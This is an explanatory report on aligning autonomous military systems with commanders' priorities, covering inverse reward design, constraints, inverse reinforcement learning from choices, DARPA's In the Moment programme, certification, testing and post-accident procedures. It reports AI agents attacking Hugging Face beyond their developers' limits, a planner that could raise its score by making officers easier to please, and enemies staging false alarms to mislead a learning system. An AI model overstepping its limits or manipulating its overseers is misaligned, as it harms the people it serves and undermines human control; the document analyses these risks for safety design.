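Real AI systems have since acted against their developers' limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Blycha and colleagues cite the incident in arguing for stronger legal controls. The agents were software in a test, not weapons, but after this attack designers can't dismiss Hamilton's scenario as science fiction.

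### Treating the written objective as evidence

Designers can't write a penalty for something they haven't thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine treat its written objective as evidence of what the designers meant, not as a complete definition. Its example is a robot built to cross grass and dirt that later meets lava. The designer tested the robot where there was no lava, so the objective contains no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the objective literally may drive in.

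Their method assumes that designers choose a formula because it produces good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights that the designers wrote, and $w^*$ is the set they meant. $\tilde{\phi}$ describes the behaviour that the written weights produce in the original environment, for example its average time and exposure. The product $w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}$ is therefore the true value of that behaviour. The number $\beta$ measures how well the designers write objectives. The machine can then use Bayes' rule to infer from the written weights a range of weights that the designers might have meant.

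Suppose engineers tuned the evacuation vehicle in summer, with weights of 1 for time and 0.2 for exposure. In January a new route takes 12 minutes with an exposure of 15, but it includes two kilometres of ice. The formula as written gives this route a penalty of 15, lower than route C's 19. But because there was no ice in summer, the vehicle would have behaved the same then whether the engineers meant ice to add nothing or 5 points per kilometre. At 5 points per kilometre, the icy route's penalty is 25. A vehicle designed to be cautious compares the worst plausible penalties, 25 and 19, and takes route C.

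Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The designer's map had only dirt and grass around the target, but the test map was 5% lava. Robots that used the method avoided lava reliably when their sensors had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. They also avoided it when they had only raw measurements.

The method makes a machine cautious about everything new, including improvements, so the vehicle may also avoid a smooth new road that engineers build in January. The authors expected follow-up questions to the designer to be an important remedy. The vehicle could ask how many minutes avoiding a kilometre of ice is worth, which would be another kind of referral. The tests also involved no human designers and used simple objectives, in which each feature has one weight.

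Inverse reward design should apply only to preferences, not to constraints. If a vehicle treated an order to stay 500 metres from a school only as evidence of what headquarters wanted, it might infer that the order was meant to protect pupils, and so drive past the school on a Sunday. But headquarters may have had another reason, such as families sheltering in the building. The machine may respond to uncertainty about what its designers meant by becoming more careful, but never by removing a constraint.

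### A constraint depends on what the machine perceives

In one version of the lava experiment, the robot first had to classify every square as dirt, grass or target. It had no category for anything else, so it could mistake lava for the target. All the methods, including inverse reward design, did much worse because the error came before any reasoning about objectives.

Constraints have the same weakness. The evacuation vehicle stays out of the forbidden zone by comparing its position with a map. If its position reading is off by 80 metres, or the map predates the latest order, the vehicle can pass every check while driving through the zone. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises this objection to Arkin's governor, asking how anyone could ensure that it classifies people correctly when fighters may not wear uniforms.

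Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume accurate identification, and that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. They expected machines to outperform people eventually because machines can have more sensors and process data faster. That may happen for some tasks, but the Patriot's radar already detected aircraft that its crew could not see, and its computer still classified one of them, a Tornado, as a missile.

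The objection is correct. With a constraint, a supplier can promise only that the machine will take no action that its own data show to be forbidden. A constraint is still better than a penalty, which depends on the same data and can fail even when the data are right.

Designers can base constraints on things that machines measure well, such as time and place, and leave judgements about people to humans. They can add a margin for error, so that a vehicle required to stay 500 metres from a school stays 580 metres away if its position may be wrong by 80 metres. They can also give each piece of data an expiry time. When a map expires, the program should treat the routes that depend on it as uncertain and refer them to a person, because the lack of a warning on an old map is weak evidence that a road is permitted.

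The software that checks the rules should also have its own source of information. If the route planner and the checker both misread 2% of road signs because they share a camera, they will make the same mistakes and the checker will not catch them. If they had separate sensors that failed independently, both would misread the same sign only 0.04% of the time. But fog, smoke and jamming tend to affect several sensors at once, so testers should measure how often the two fail together instead of multiplying their individual error rates.

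## Letting the machine's objective and the commander's expectations adjust together

In a decision model built from constraints and weights, someone still has to choose the weights, and the right choice changes during a mission. For example, an evacuation vehicle may leave at noon with orders to put concealment before speed. By two o'clock the fighting has moved away and the patient is bleeding, but the vehicle still moves slowly under the trees because its software is correctly following an objective set for the conditions at noon.

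Busy commanders who have to enter new weights each time will sometimes forget, and few could say how many minutes a point of exposure is worth, so designers would like the machine to learn a commander's priorities from what the commander does. However, a machine with a changing objective is harder to predict, so the commander also has to keep learning what it will do. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, which would mean that engineers cannot finish it before delivery.

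*DoubleAgents* (2025) studied the human side of this process with an AI system that planned and sent emails. Users grew more comfortable delegating as the system's behaviour became more predictable and easier to understand. Their comfort with letting it write clarification emails did not change significantly, which suggests they were learning what the system could do rather than merely getting used to it.

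### How a machine infers weights from choices

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) describes two experiments at the University of Michigan that tested whether learning a person's weights improves trust. Each participant played a soldier searching a simulated town for gunmen. Before each building, a drone reported the chance of a threat inside, and an automated adviser recommended either using an armoured robot for protection or going in without it. The participant always made the final choice. The robot took about 15 seconds to deploy, but a soldier who met a threat without it lost 5 points of health.

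The adviser scored each option with a reward function:

$R = -w_h h - w_c c$

Here $h$ is the cost to health, $c$ is the cost in time, and the two weights add up to 1. A person with $w_h = 0.9$ cares far more about safety than about speed. A person's $w_h$ is unknown, so the adviser assigns a probability to every possible value and updates these probabilities after each choice. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

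The update needs a model of how people respond to advice. Bhat and Shi assumed that a person follows a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, $t$, and otherwise decides alone. Somebody deciding alone is more likely to pick the option that is better by their own weights. The probability that they end up doing what the adviser recommended is therefore

$P(\text{follow}) = t + (1-t)q$

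where $q$ is the probability that they would have chosen the same option unaided.

Suppose the adviser's model allows only for a cautious person or a hurried one, and assigns a 50% probability to each. At this building, a cautious person deciding alone would use the robot 80% of the time, and a hurried one 30%. Trust is 0.5, and the adviser recommends going in without the robot.

The probability that the person would reject the advice and use the robot anyway was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for a cautious person and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for a hurried one. If the person does this, the probability that they are cautious rises from 50% to 0.40/0.55, or 73%. The probability of following the advice was 0.60 for a cautious person and 0.85 for a hurried one, so if the person follows it, the probability that they are cautious falls to 41%.

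Agreement changes the estimate less than refusal does because the person may have agreed out of trust. With trust at 0.9, agreement lowers the probability of caution only to 49%. A commander who follows nearly every recommendation therefore gives the machine almost no information about their priorities. If an engineer left trust out of the model and treated every agreement as the person's own preference, the probability would drop to 22%, and the machine would be learning from its own advice.

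### When correct advice counts as a failure

The adviser also estimated each person's trust with the Beta model, which requires each recommendation to be classed as a success or failure after every building. Bhat and Shi counted a recommendation as a failure if it turned out worse than the alternative, judged by the person's own weights.

For example, a related simulation in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) sets the costs of meeting a threat unprotected and of deploying the robot at 10 each. Suppose the adviser recommends the robot and there is a gunman inside. For a person with a health weight of 0.7, using the robot costs 3 and going without it costs 7, so the advice succeeded. For a person with a health weight of 0.3, using the robot costs 7 and going without it costs 3, so the advice failed, even though the threat was real and the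 robot prevented an injury.

An adviser that puts safety first, as specified, can therefore lose the second person's trust without making a technical error. Few soldiers would prefer the injury, but a commander with patients waiting might well risk damage to an empty vehicle to save ten minutes.

Matching a person's weights does not guarantee trust either. In the simulation, trust stayed low when both the person and the adviser were extremely averse to risk. Suppose both have a health weight of 0.9, 30% of buildings contain a threat, and the adviser knows nothing more about any particular building. Using the robot always carries a penalty of 1, while going without it carries an average penalty of 2.7. The adviser therefore recommends the robot every time, which is correct by the person's own weights. But a person who judges by outcomes will count the advice as wrong in the 70% of buildings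 that turn out to contain no threat.

Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between matching such a person completely and not at all. It might be better to show a commander the odds again alongside the outcome, so that the commander can judge whether the advice was reasonable when the machine gave it.

In the simulation, a mismatch in weights reduced trust mainly when threats were common. A machine with the wrong priorities can therefore seem trustworthy during weeks of quiet patrols, then lose its commander's trust when threats become common.

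### What adaptation changed

The experiments involved 54 students, 30 in the first and 24 in the second. Each student completed three missions of 40 buildings, with a different adviser on each, and rated their trust after every building. The three advisers worked as follows:

- The **non-learner** had fixed weights and assumed that the person shared them.
- The **non-adaptive learner** estimated the person's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own fixed weights.
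- The **adaptive learner** estimated the person's weights and adopted them.

In the first experiment, the learning began with a good estimate of the participants' weights, based on data from earlier participants in the same task. In the second, it began with every weight equally likely.

| Measure | Starting estimate | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | Good | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
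| Average trust (0 to 1) | None | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Good | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | None | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (7-point scale) | Good | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Intention to rely on it (7-point scale) | None | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance | Good | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Team performance | None | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

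When there was no good starting estimate of people's weights, adapting to those weights clearly raised trust and reduced participants' workload. Learning the weights without acting on them had almost no effect.

When the starting estimate was good, adaptation did not increase trust, probably because there was little left to learn. People also intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that even its small adjustments made it seem less predictable. That is plausible, but reliance was the only one of seven measures that differed significantly, so the result could also be due to chance.

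Team performance, which combined remaining health and time according to each person's stated preferences, did not differ significantly in either experiment. Bhat and colleagues think that people usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and so made similar choices whichever adviser they had. The adaptive learner had mostly learned to agree with them. In the second experiment, people with the adaptive learner followed more advice and felt that they were doing better, although their measured performance did not improve. A commander's trust can likewise rise because the machine has learned to recommend what the commander would have done anyway. The lower workload may still be useful, but such a machine is a poor safeguard against the commander's mistakes.

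Asking commanders about their priorities before a mission might bring much of the benefit of adaptation without a machine that changes in the field. The non-learner reached a trust of 0.73 when its weights were already close to the participants' own, while the adaptive learner reached only 0.65 without a good starting estimate. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people. A good estimate was also easy to get in this case because the students were so similar and had only two actions and two goals to consider.

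### Teaching the machine on purpose

The adviser in these experiments learned by watching people who were busy with something else. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats learning as a game in which person and robot work together. Both try to maximise the same total reward:

$\max \; E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right]$

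At each step $t$, $s_t$ is the situation, and $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot. The factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The person's priorities, $\theta$, determine the reward, and at the start only the person knows them. This gives the robot a reason to ask questions and the person a reason to teach. One of the main results, as Bhat and Shi summarise it, is that a person who simply does what is best for themselves may not teach effectively.

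The routes from the evacuation example show why. Route C is 4 minutes faster than route B but has 15 more points of exposure. If the commander chooses C, the vehicle learns only that a point of exposure is worth less than about 0.27 minutes. If tomorrow's best route is both faster and better hidden than the others, the vehicle will learn nothing from the choice. In a rehearsal, the commander could choose between two practice routes, one of which takes 6 minutes longer but has 40 fewer points of exposure, or 0.15 minutes a point. Choosing the slower route would put the value of a point between 0.15 and 0.27 minutes, while choosing the faster one would put it between 0 and 0.15.

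Jaime Fisac and colleagues developed a solution in which the person chooses actions that reveal their objective, and the robot interprets the actions on that assumption. The robot learns faster this way, but it could misread a commander who is not trying to teach it. If the commander takes a detour to drop off a spare radio, for example, the vehicle might treat the detour as a lesson about concealment.

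In a study by Yuan and colleagues, a person supervised a group of robots and corrected them according to an objective that only the person knew. The robots learned the objective from the corrections, while the person revised their view of what the robots had learned. Bhat and Shi report that the study found evidence of learning on both sides. A commander needs to know the machine's current assumptions to give useful corrections, so the vehicle's display should show the rate it is using to weigh exposure against time, such as 0.2 minutes per point of exposure.

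In simulations, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared a robot that followed orders literally with one that acted on its estimate of what the person wanted. They concluded that a robot should not simply obey a person who does not act rationally. Tired commanders often act irrationally, but a machine that overrules them may have misread both the commander and the situation, and the commander is still responsible for the outcome. The machine could instead ask the commander to confirm a lawful order that contradicts the priorities it has learned, and carry it out if the commander does. It should obey an order to stop without asking for confirmation.

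### Judging a whole course of interaction

Most current methods for aligning AI models judge one output at a time. People rate or compare outputs, engineers train a reward model $\hat r$ to predict those judgements, and the AI system learns to maximise

$\max_{\pi} \; E\left[\hat r(x, y)\right]$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, and $\pi$ is the system's policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses what to do. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, propose judging a whole course of interaction instead:

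$\max_{\pi} \; E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, a_t, b_t, p_t)\right]$

The sum covers every step of the collaboration, from 1 to $T$. At each step, the reward $r$ depends on the situation $x_t$, the human's action $a_t$, the AI system's action $b_t$, and everything that has happened before ($p_t$). So the value of an action can change with the history of the collaboration, whereas in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning the person's priorities are hidden but normally fixed.

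An action that people like at the time can therefore score badly overall. Suppose a route planner always shows one confident answer, and officers rate it 9 out of 10. Over ten trips it earns 90 points, but by the tenth the officers have stopped checking its answers, and an accident on a flooded road takes away 60 points, leaving 30. A planner that asks the officer to confirm one doubtful fact on each trip is more annoying, so it gets only 7 out of 10 each time, but its total is 70 if the checks prevent the accident.

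Chen and colleagues drew on a workshop with 70 participants and did not test the formula in an experiment. The formula also does not determine $r$, so somebody still has to decide what a good course of interaction is. The machine also influences the later behaviour of the officers whose judgement it is meant to satisfy, so a planner could improve its total by making them easier to please.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) raise this problem for trust calibration in general. Calibration requires a stable standard to compare trust with, but an AI system that changes a person's beliefs, preferences or goals also changes that standard. A designer can partly guard against this by recording the commander's priorities before the mission and asking about any large change afterwards.

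Benk and Sokol also distinguish three levels of decision: choosing between options, choosing a way to decide, and working out what the goals and options are. Learned weights help only with the first. They may help a commander choose between three roads out of a flooded village, but they would not help the commander realise that the patients would be safer upstairs until morning. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration works for well-defined problems. Their argument is a good reason for the machine to report when none of its options scores well, so that somebody asks whether it is solving the right problem.

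### DARPA's In the Moment programme

In the Moment is a DARPA programme that investigates whether people delegate more to decision aids that share their priorities. DARPA (2022) planned it as a 3.5-year programme on medical triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first and experts often disagree. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, programme manager Turek defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. This is closer to what other researchers call reliance.

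The researchers first give people hard triage choices to measure their attributes, such as how strongly they favour saving the most lives. They then show the same people decisions by aids with similar or different attributes. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, Kitware, one of the contractors, explains that its aid uses a language model to rate how strongly each option reflects an attribute. The aid then uses simple arithmetic to select the option closest to the person's profile. If a medic scores 0.8 for saving the most lives, the aid selects an option rated 0.7 over one rated 0.3.

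*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial with 32 medical professionals in which alignment did not significantly predict trust. After the team made the scenarios clearer, alignment predicted trust and delegation for one attribute, the preference for saving the most lives, but not for the weight people gave to patients' later quality of life. When the team rescored the same data with a new method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. But researchers who change their scoring after a disappointing result can mistake noise for a pattern, so this finding needed a fresh test.

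*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a later study by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, tested other attributes with 64 military medical participants, most of them probably combat medics. Alignment predicted trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Participants who had to choose between an aligned aid and a baseline aid chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This matches the target that Kitware gives for the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 and added cyber defence. But the participants were choosing between two machines, so the result does not show that medics would rather delegate a decision than make it themselves.

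More delegation also doesn't mean better judgement. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people who saw information in a graph they could inspect intended to delegate more, but the graph did not reliably reduce mismatches between their trust and their delegation.

Copying a person's priorities can also be dangerous. One of the attributes that McVay and colleagues tested, "affiliation focus", measures how strongly someone prioritizes patients from their own unit. An aid that copied a medic's strong affiliation focus might break the Geneva Conventions by treating a lightly wounded comrade before a dying enemy, and the medic might trust it more for doing so. The legal constraint therefore has to apply before any learned preference.

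Alignment is also only one reason to delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) weighs alignment together with the machine's accuracy and its reach (the actions available to it). The paper proves that when values differ, a person should be willing to delegate every kind of problem only if alignment is nearly perfect. A modest match in attributes might justify delegating a narrow task to a machine that is very good at it, but not handing over a whole mission.

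### Four loops at different speeds

Some adjustments should take a minute and others should take months. Heijnen and colleagues organise them into a socio-technical feedback loop, which consists of four connected loops:

- **Governance** is the slowest loop. Legislators, policymakers and reviewers set the laws, principles and conditions of use.
- **Design** turns these into requirements, with commanders, lawyers, engineers and other affected people involved.
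- **Development** builds the system, trains the people who will use it, and checks that the two work together as intended.
- **Operation** is the fastest loop. The unit configures the system for a mission, uses it and watches what it does.

The slower loops set limits for the faster ones, and people use what they learn in the faster loops to revise the slower ones. If the evacuation vehicle is too slow for a bleeding patient, the commander changes the weight within a minute. If ten commanders have to make the same change, the designers should reconsider the default, and the developers then build and check the new version. If commanders keep asking for weights beyond the range that reviewers approved, the question goes to governance, where the reviewers may approve a wider range or find that commanders are using the vehicle for something it should not do.

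Heijnen and colleagues warn against letting developers make value judgements that belong in design. The engineer who set the hospital vehicle's weight to 1 because the software required a number made such a judgement. Heijnen and colleagues also point out a neglected period between development and operation, when users adapt a finished system to a particular mission. Methods to support this step are lacking, although it is often the best time for a commander to set priorities.

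The framework depends on people cooperating openly across organisations, which Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge is rare in practice. The loops can also get out of sync. If a review takes six months and engineers release new software every month, the reviewers will report on a version that is six releases old. An army can prevent this by blocking any release that changes reviewed behaviour until the review is complete.

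For the evacuation vehicle, the authority to make changes might look like this. The times are illustrative.

| What may change | Who decides | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for speed and concealment, within the reviewed range | Commander | Minutes |
| Learned estimate of the commander's weights | Machine proposes, commander accepts | Between trips |
| A zone that headquarters has closed | The headquarters that closed it | Minutes to hours |
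| The permitted range of weights, or the learning method | Designers and reviewers | Weeks or months |
| Constraints that implement the law | Designers, only after legal review | Weeks or months |

The second row prevents the machine from using what it learns to change a setting without authorisation. Bhat and Shi's adaptive learner adopted new weights during the mission without asking for approval, which was harmless in a game. A military vehicle could instead report that the commander's last five choices suggest a higher weight on speed, show how the next route would change, and wait for an answer.

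### Risks of learning in service

A machine that learns from choices can learn a commander's bad habits. An exhausted officer may take the fastest road every night because it takes the least thought, and the vehicle may infer that the officer doesn't care about concealment. It can also treat a forced choice as a preference. If the covered road is blocked for a week, the officer will take the exposed one seven times, whatever the officer's priorities. The software should therefore learn only from choices with at least two workable options, and the commander should be able to delete examples. Even a perfectly learned preference may be wrong for the mission. Bhat and colleagues doubt that a person's own values are always best for the team's task. Comparing the learned weights with those of other experienced officers could reveal an unusual habit, though the unusual officer may be right.

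Small changes can also add up to behaviour that reviewers never approved. If a rule lets a weight rise by up to 10% per mission, the weight could reach about 2.6 times its original value after ten missions. The limit should instead be a fixed distance from the reviewed value. Drift is especially hard to notice when the commander's expectations change along with the machine, because each new recommendation looks normal compared with the last. An outsider could detect the drift by repeating the original rehearsal every few weeks.

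Adaptation can make a machine less predictable even when every change is an improvement. The commander who taught the vehicle may know why it now takes the open road, but the drivers behind it and the officer on the next shift do not. Designers can restrict changes to agreed times, announce each one with an example, and let the commander return to the previous setting. They can also store separate preferences for each commander, so that the night officer doesn't inherit the day officer's weights. The first Michigan experiment suggests that fixed weights may be better if commanders' priorities differ very little.

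Opponents can exploit both learning and predictability. Heijnen and colleagues include an enemy anticipating an AI system's predictable behaviour in their list of side effects to prevent. An enemy could also stage situations that teach the system the wrong lesson. For example, repeated false alarms along a covered road might teach an evacuation vehicle to prefer the open one. The Michigan experiments did not test this danger, because the threats were random and nobody was trying to fool the adviser.

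One defence is to treat facts and priorities separately. Reports of danger should change the vehicle's estimate of a road's risk, which people can check against other sources, but not its estimate of how much the commander values concealment. The vehicle can also vary its choice between permitted routes with nearly equal scores, which gives an observer less of a pattern to learn. It stays predictable to its own side if it sends the commander the route before leaving.

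### Who interprets values

Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023), in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, think there is a limit to what a machine should adjust by itself. They distinguish legal principles, values and goals: "Principles command; values recommend; goals direct." In their example, a team's goal is to defuse a bomb. Legal principles limit what the team may do. Values guide the team where the principles give no answer, such as whether to accept one death to save many people, or to preserve the team's ability to continue its mission.

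Hunt and colleagues believe that people and robots can align their goals and principles. They doubt that anyone can define social values clearly enough for a machine to judge actions by them, because what a value requires depends on the context. The team's human members and overseers must therefore interpret the values. Webb and Hunt say this must continue during the mission, and they include commanders and political decision-makers among the people whose values matter.

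The Michigan adviser learned how one person had traded health against time in the past. This did capture something about that person's values, and Hunt and colleagues suggest that a robot could infer its teammates' goals with inverse reinforcement learning. But the adviser could not determine whether the same trade-off still applied in circumstances that the formula did not describe.

Suppose the evacuation vehicle has learned from fifty trips that its commander accepts ten extra minutes to stay hidden. On the next trip, the patient is a child, and her parents are waiting in the open for the vehicle to return for them. The vehicle can calculate the delay on each route and flag that this trip differs from the previous fifty. The commander, or a medic authorized to act for the commander, has to decide whether a ten-minute delay to stay hidden is still acceptable. If the radio might fail, they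 have to consider such cases before the vehicle leaves.

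## Testing before release and returning to service after an error

Somebody has to decide whether an evacuation vehicle is reliable enough to carry its first patient and, after its first accident, whether it may carry more patients. Both decisions depend on how often the vehicle fails, and a record of successful test drives is weaker evidence of its failure rate than it seems.

### How much a clean record shows

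Suppose a vehicle completes $n$ test trips without failing. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trips are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually find the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%, and use it as an upper bound with 95% confidence:

$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty clean trips rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%. To show that a vehicle fails less than once in 1,000 trips, the army needs about 3,000 clean trips. If one trip fails, it needs about 4,700 trips in total.

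A test this strict will also reject some good vehicles. A vehicle that fails on average once in 10,000 trips, ten times better than the requirement, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trips. The army should therefore decide before the test how it will respond to a single failure, because afterwards everyone involved will have a reason to call the failure a fluke.

The formula also assumes that the test trips resemble those in the field. If only 30 of the 3,000 trips had ice on the road, the upper bound for icy roads is 10%, not 0.1%. A fault that occurs on one icy trip in 20 has a 21% chance of never appearing in those 30. Testers should calculate the bound separately for each situation that matters. No number of trips will reveal a priority missing from the specification, as with the hospital vehicle and the spinal injury.

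Ten vehicles that each make eight trips a day need more than five weeks to complete 3,000 trips. Simulation is much faster, but a million simulated trips put a bound only on the failure rate in the simulator.

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe a "trust gap" in spacecraft autonomy: operators won't trust an AI system that has had little testing, and won't allow much testing of a system they don't trust. They propose testing a control program in stages, with set criteria it must meet before moving to the next. Engineers first run the program in simple simulations, then in detailed ones, and then on the processor that will fly. Next they connect it to real sensors and motors, let it steer laboratory robots that imitate a spacecraft's motion, and finally try it in orbit.

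At every stage of testing, the program's decisions must affect what it encounters next. Engineers often test with recorded data instead, which hides some failures. If a vehicle's software turns left while the recording continues to the right, the testers never find out what was on the left. For use in orbit, Hobbs and colleagues add one program that monitors for signs of poor performance and another that blocks commands that would break a safety limit.

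Early experiments in space mostly let AI control where a spacecraft points, not where it goes, probably because a pointing error is easier to survive. An army could similarly let a new vehicle deliver drinking water for a few months before it carries patients, and use those trips as evidence of its reliability.

### What an update does to the evidence

The 3,000 clean trips are evidence about one version of the software with one range of settings. If the supplier releases a new version every month, testing at the rate above will never catch up.

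How much of the earlier test evidence still applies depends on what changed. A new display font should not affect how the vehicle drives, and engineers can check that the driving code is identical. If the supplier has retrained the part that recognises obstacles, the vehicle may now miss objects that the old version detected, even if it is better on average. On their own, 100 trips without a failure in the new version rule out only failure rates above 3%. Testers can reduce the work by repeating the hardest cases from earlier tests first, because a new version that fails those needs no further trials.

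A new setting, like new code, can make a vehicle behave in ways that were never tested. A vehicle that has always been set to put concealment first may have made all its test trips at walking pace. If the commander then doubles the weight on speed, the vehicle will take corners and cross ditches faster than it did in any test.

A weapon needs a new review after any change that could alter the reviewers' answers. Examples are software that selects targets differently, a move from open sea to a harbour, or permission to operate for six hours instead of one. The legal adviser should judge whether a new review is needed, not the supplier, which has an interest in avoiding delay. The adviser should compare the changed weapon and its use with what reviewers last approved, not with last month's version.

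### The case for certification

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the debate focuses too much on control at the moment of attack. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she calls for "meaningful human certification" of weapons instead of meaningful human control.

She supports this with two disasters in which people had control. In April 1994 American fighter pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a surveillance aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighter pilots didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target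 was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the planners had faulty maps and their review did not catch the mistake.

Cummings concludes that stress, time pressure and partial information make last-moment human control unreliable, and that human control is most useful earlier. She wants two levels of certification. Senior decision-makers would certify that a target is lawful and under what conditions. Industry and the armed forces would certify the weapon by showing in rigorous tests that it identifies targets and follows the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. She thinks that if a weapon ever passed such tests, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

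The most serious objection, which Cummings concedes, is that nobody yet knows how to certify such systems. Engineers could not predict when an image-recognition program would make a mistake, and she judged the programs of 2019 far too unreliable for a changing battlefield. They have improved a great deal since, but better performance doesn't make rare failures easier to measure. Suppose trained soldiers misidentify one object in 100 and a machine one in 200. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating that difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level, testers would need about 3,700 trials of each, and few armies will put soldiers through that many realistic trials.

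An average can also hide the size of the worst case. Unlike a hundred drivers, who make different mistakes on different days, a hundred vehicles with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same morning.

The embassy bombing supports only part of Cummings's argument. It shows that control in the cockpit came too late, but it was also a failure of certification, because senior people had approved the wrong building as a target. A weapon that passed every engineering test would have hit it just as accurately. Cummings replies that responsibility is at least clear in such a case, which is true, but clear responsibility does not prevent the harm.

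Certification also applies only to the conditions of the test, so a commander still has to judge whether today's conditions are similar. It works best as a requirement to be met before control in the field, because a commander can't exercise much judgement over a machine whose failure rate nobody knows.

### Trust in the US Army's live-fire trials

Release tests also need to show whether soldiers will use the machine. In 2020 the US Army tested armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, with soldiers controlling them from inside modified armoured vehicles. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, compared the crews' gunnery scores with their trust.

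Four crews took part in the live firing and needed 70 points out of 100 to pass each exercise. Three of the crews passed 20 of their 21 exercises combined. The fourth, which was the least experienced, passed three of seven.

The soldiers' trust was much lower than these scores might suggest. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the operators rated the robotic vehicles 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.86 for safety, while the gunners rated them 3.50 and 3.67. Both groups gave their lowest ratings, 1.43 and 2.00, to the vehicles' autonomous capability. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, the operators rated their trust in the cameras and other systems that showed them their surroundings at 26, and the gunners rated theirs at 51.

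The soldiers had reason to be cautious because the displays had technical faults, the vehicles could travel only slowly in autonomous mode, and the crews could not always tell what had gone wrong when something failed. They did many tasks by hand even after substantial training. The good scores therefore partly measure what soldiers can do without the autonomous functions, which makes them weak evidence that the vehicle is ready for release.

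Low trust may have been the right response to an unfinished machine. To find out, testers would need to record which functions each crew switched on and how often those functions failed. They should also ask soldiers separately about functions they have used and functions they have only heard about. The gunners thought poorly of the self-driving function although they never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that the operators had influenced them. There were too few soldiers for the ratings to establish how trust spreads within a crew, but one driver's bad experience may well affect the whole crew's trust.

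### The order of work after an error

Suppose the evacuation vehicle passes its tests, enters service and drives into a flooded ditch with a patient on board. The patient survives. The unit then needs a procedure that it agreed before anyone was angry or embarrassed:

1. The commander restricts the system, by removing the function that failed or, if nobody knows which one it was, by stopping the vehicle. Until engineers know the cause, the restriction covers every vehicle with the same software.
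2. The crew preserves the record. This includes the sensor data, software version, settings and orders, and the crew saves it before anyone restarts the vehicle, because a restart may overwrite it.
3. Investigators find the cause.
4. Whoever is responsible for that cause corrects it, whether it lies in the code, the settings, the training or the orders.
5. Testers retest the vehicle, including the conditions of the accident.
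6. The commander tells the users what happened, what has changed and what the vehicle still can't do.
7. The commander restores the vehicle's authority in steps.

Restricting a system can be dangerous if the unit has nothing to replace it. The Patriot batteries switched to manual firing after the shoot-downs of 2003, but Clark and McLemore (2019), in *The Devil You Know*, doubt that they could have done so against a stronger enemy. A unit should therefore rehearse the evacuation without the self-driving function, so that it can still carry out the evacuation if the commander switches the function off.

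Clark and McLemore, both US Navy officers, would have investigators look for the cause by asking whether the AI system was right for the task, whether people used it correctly and in suitable circumstances, and whether it did something unexpected. The vehicle may have ended up in the ditch because a commander sent it out in a flood, a crew ignored a warning, or testing missed a design flaw. Investigators also need to know the conditions that day, since the same behaviour may be sensible on a dry track.

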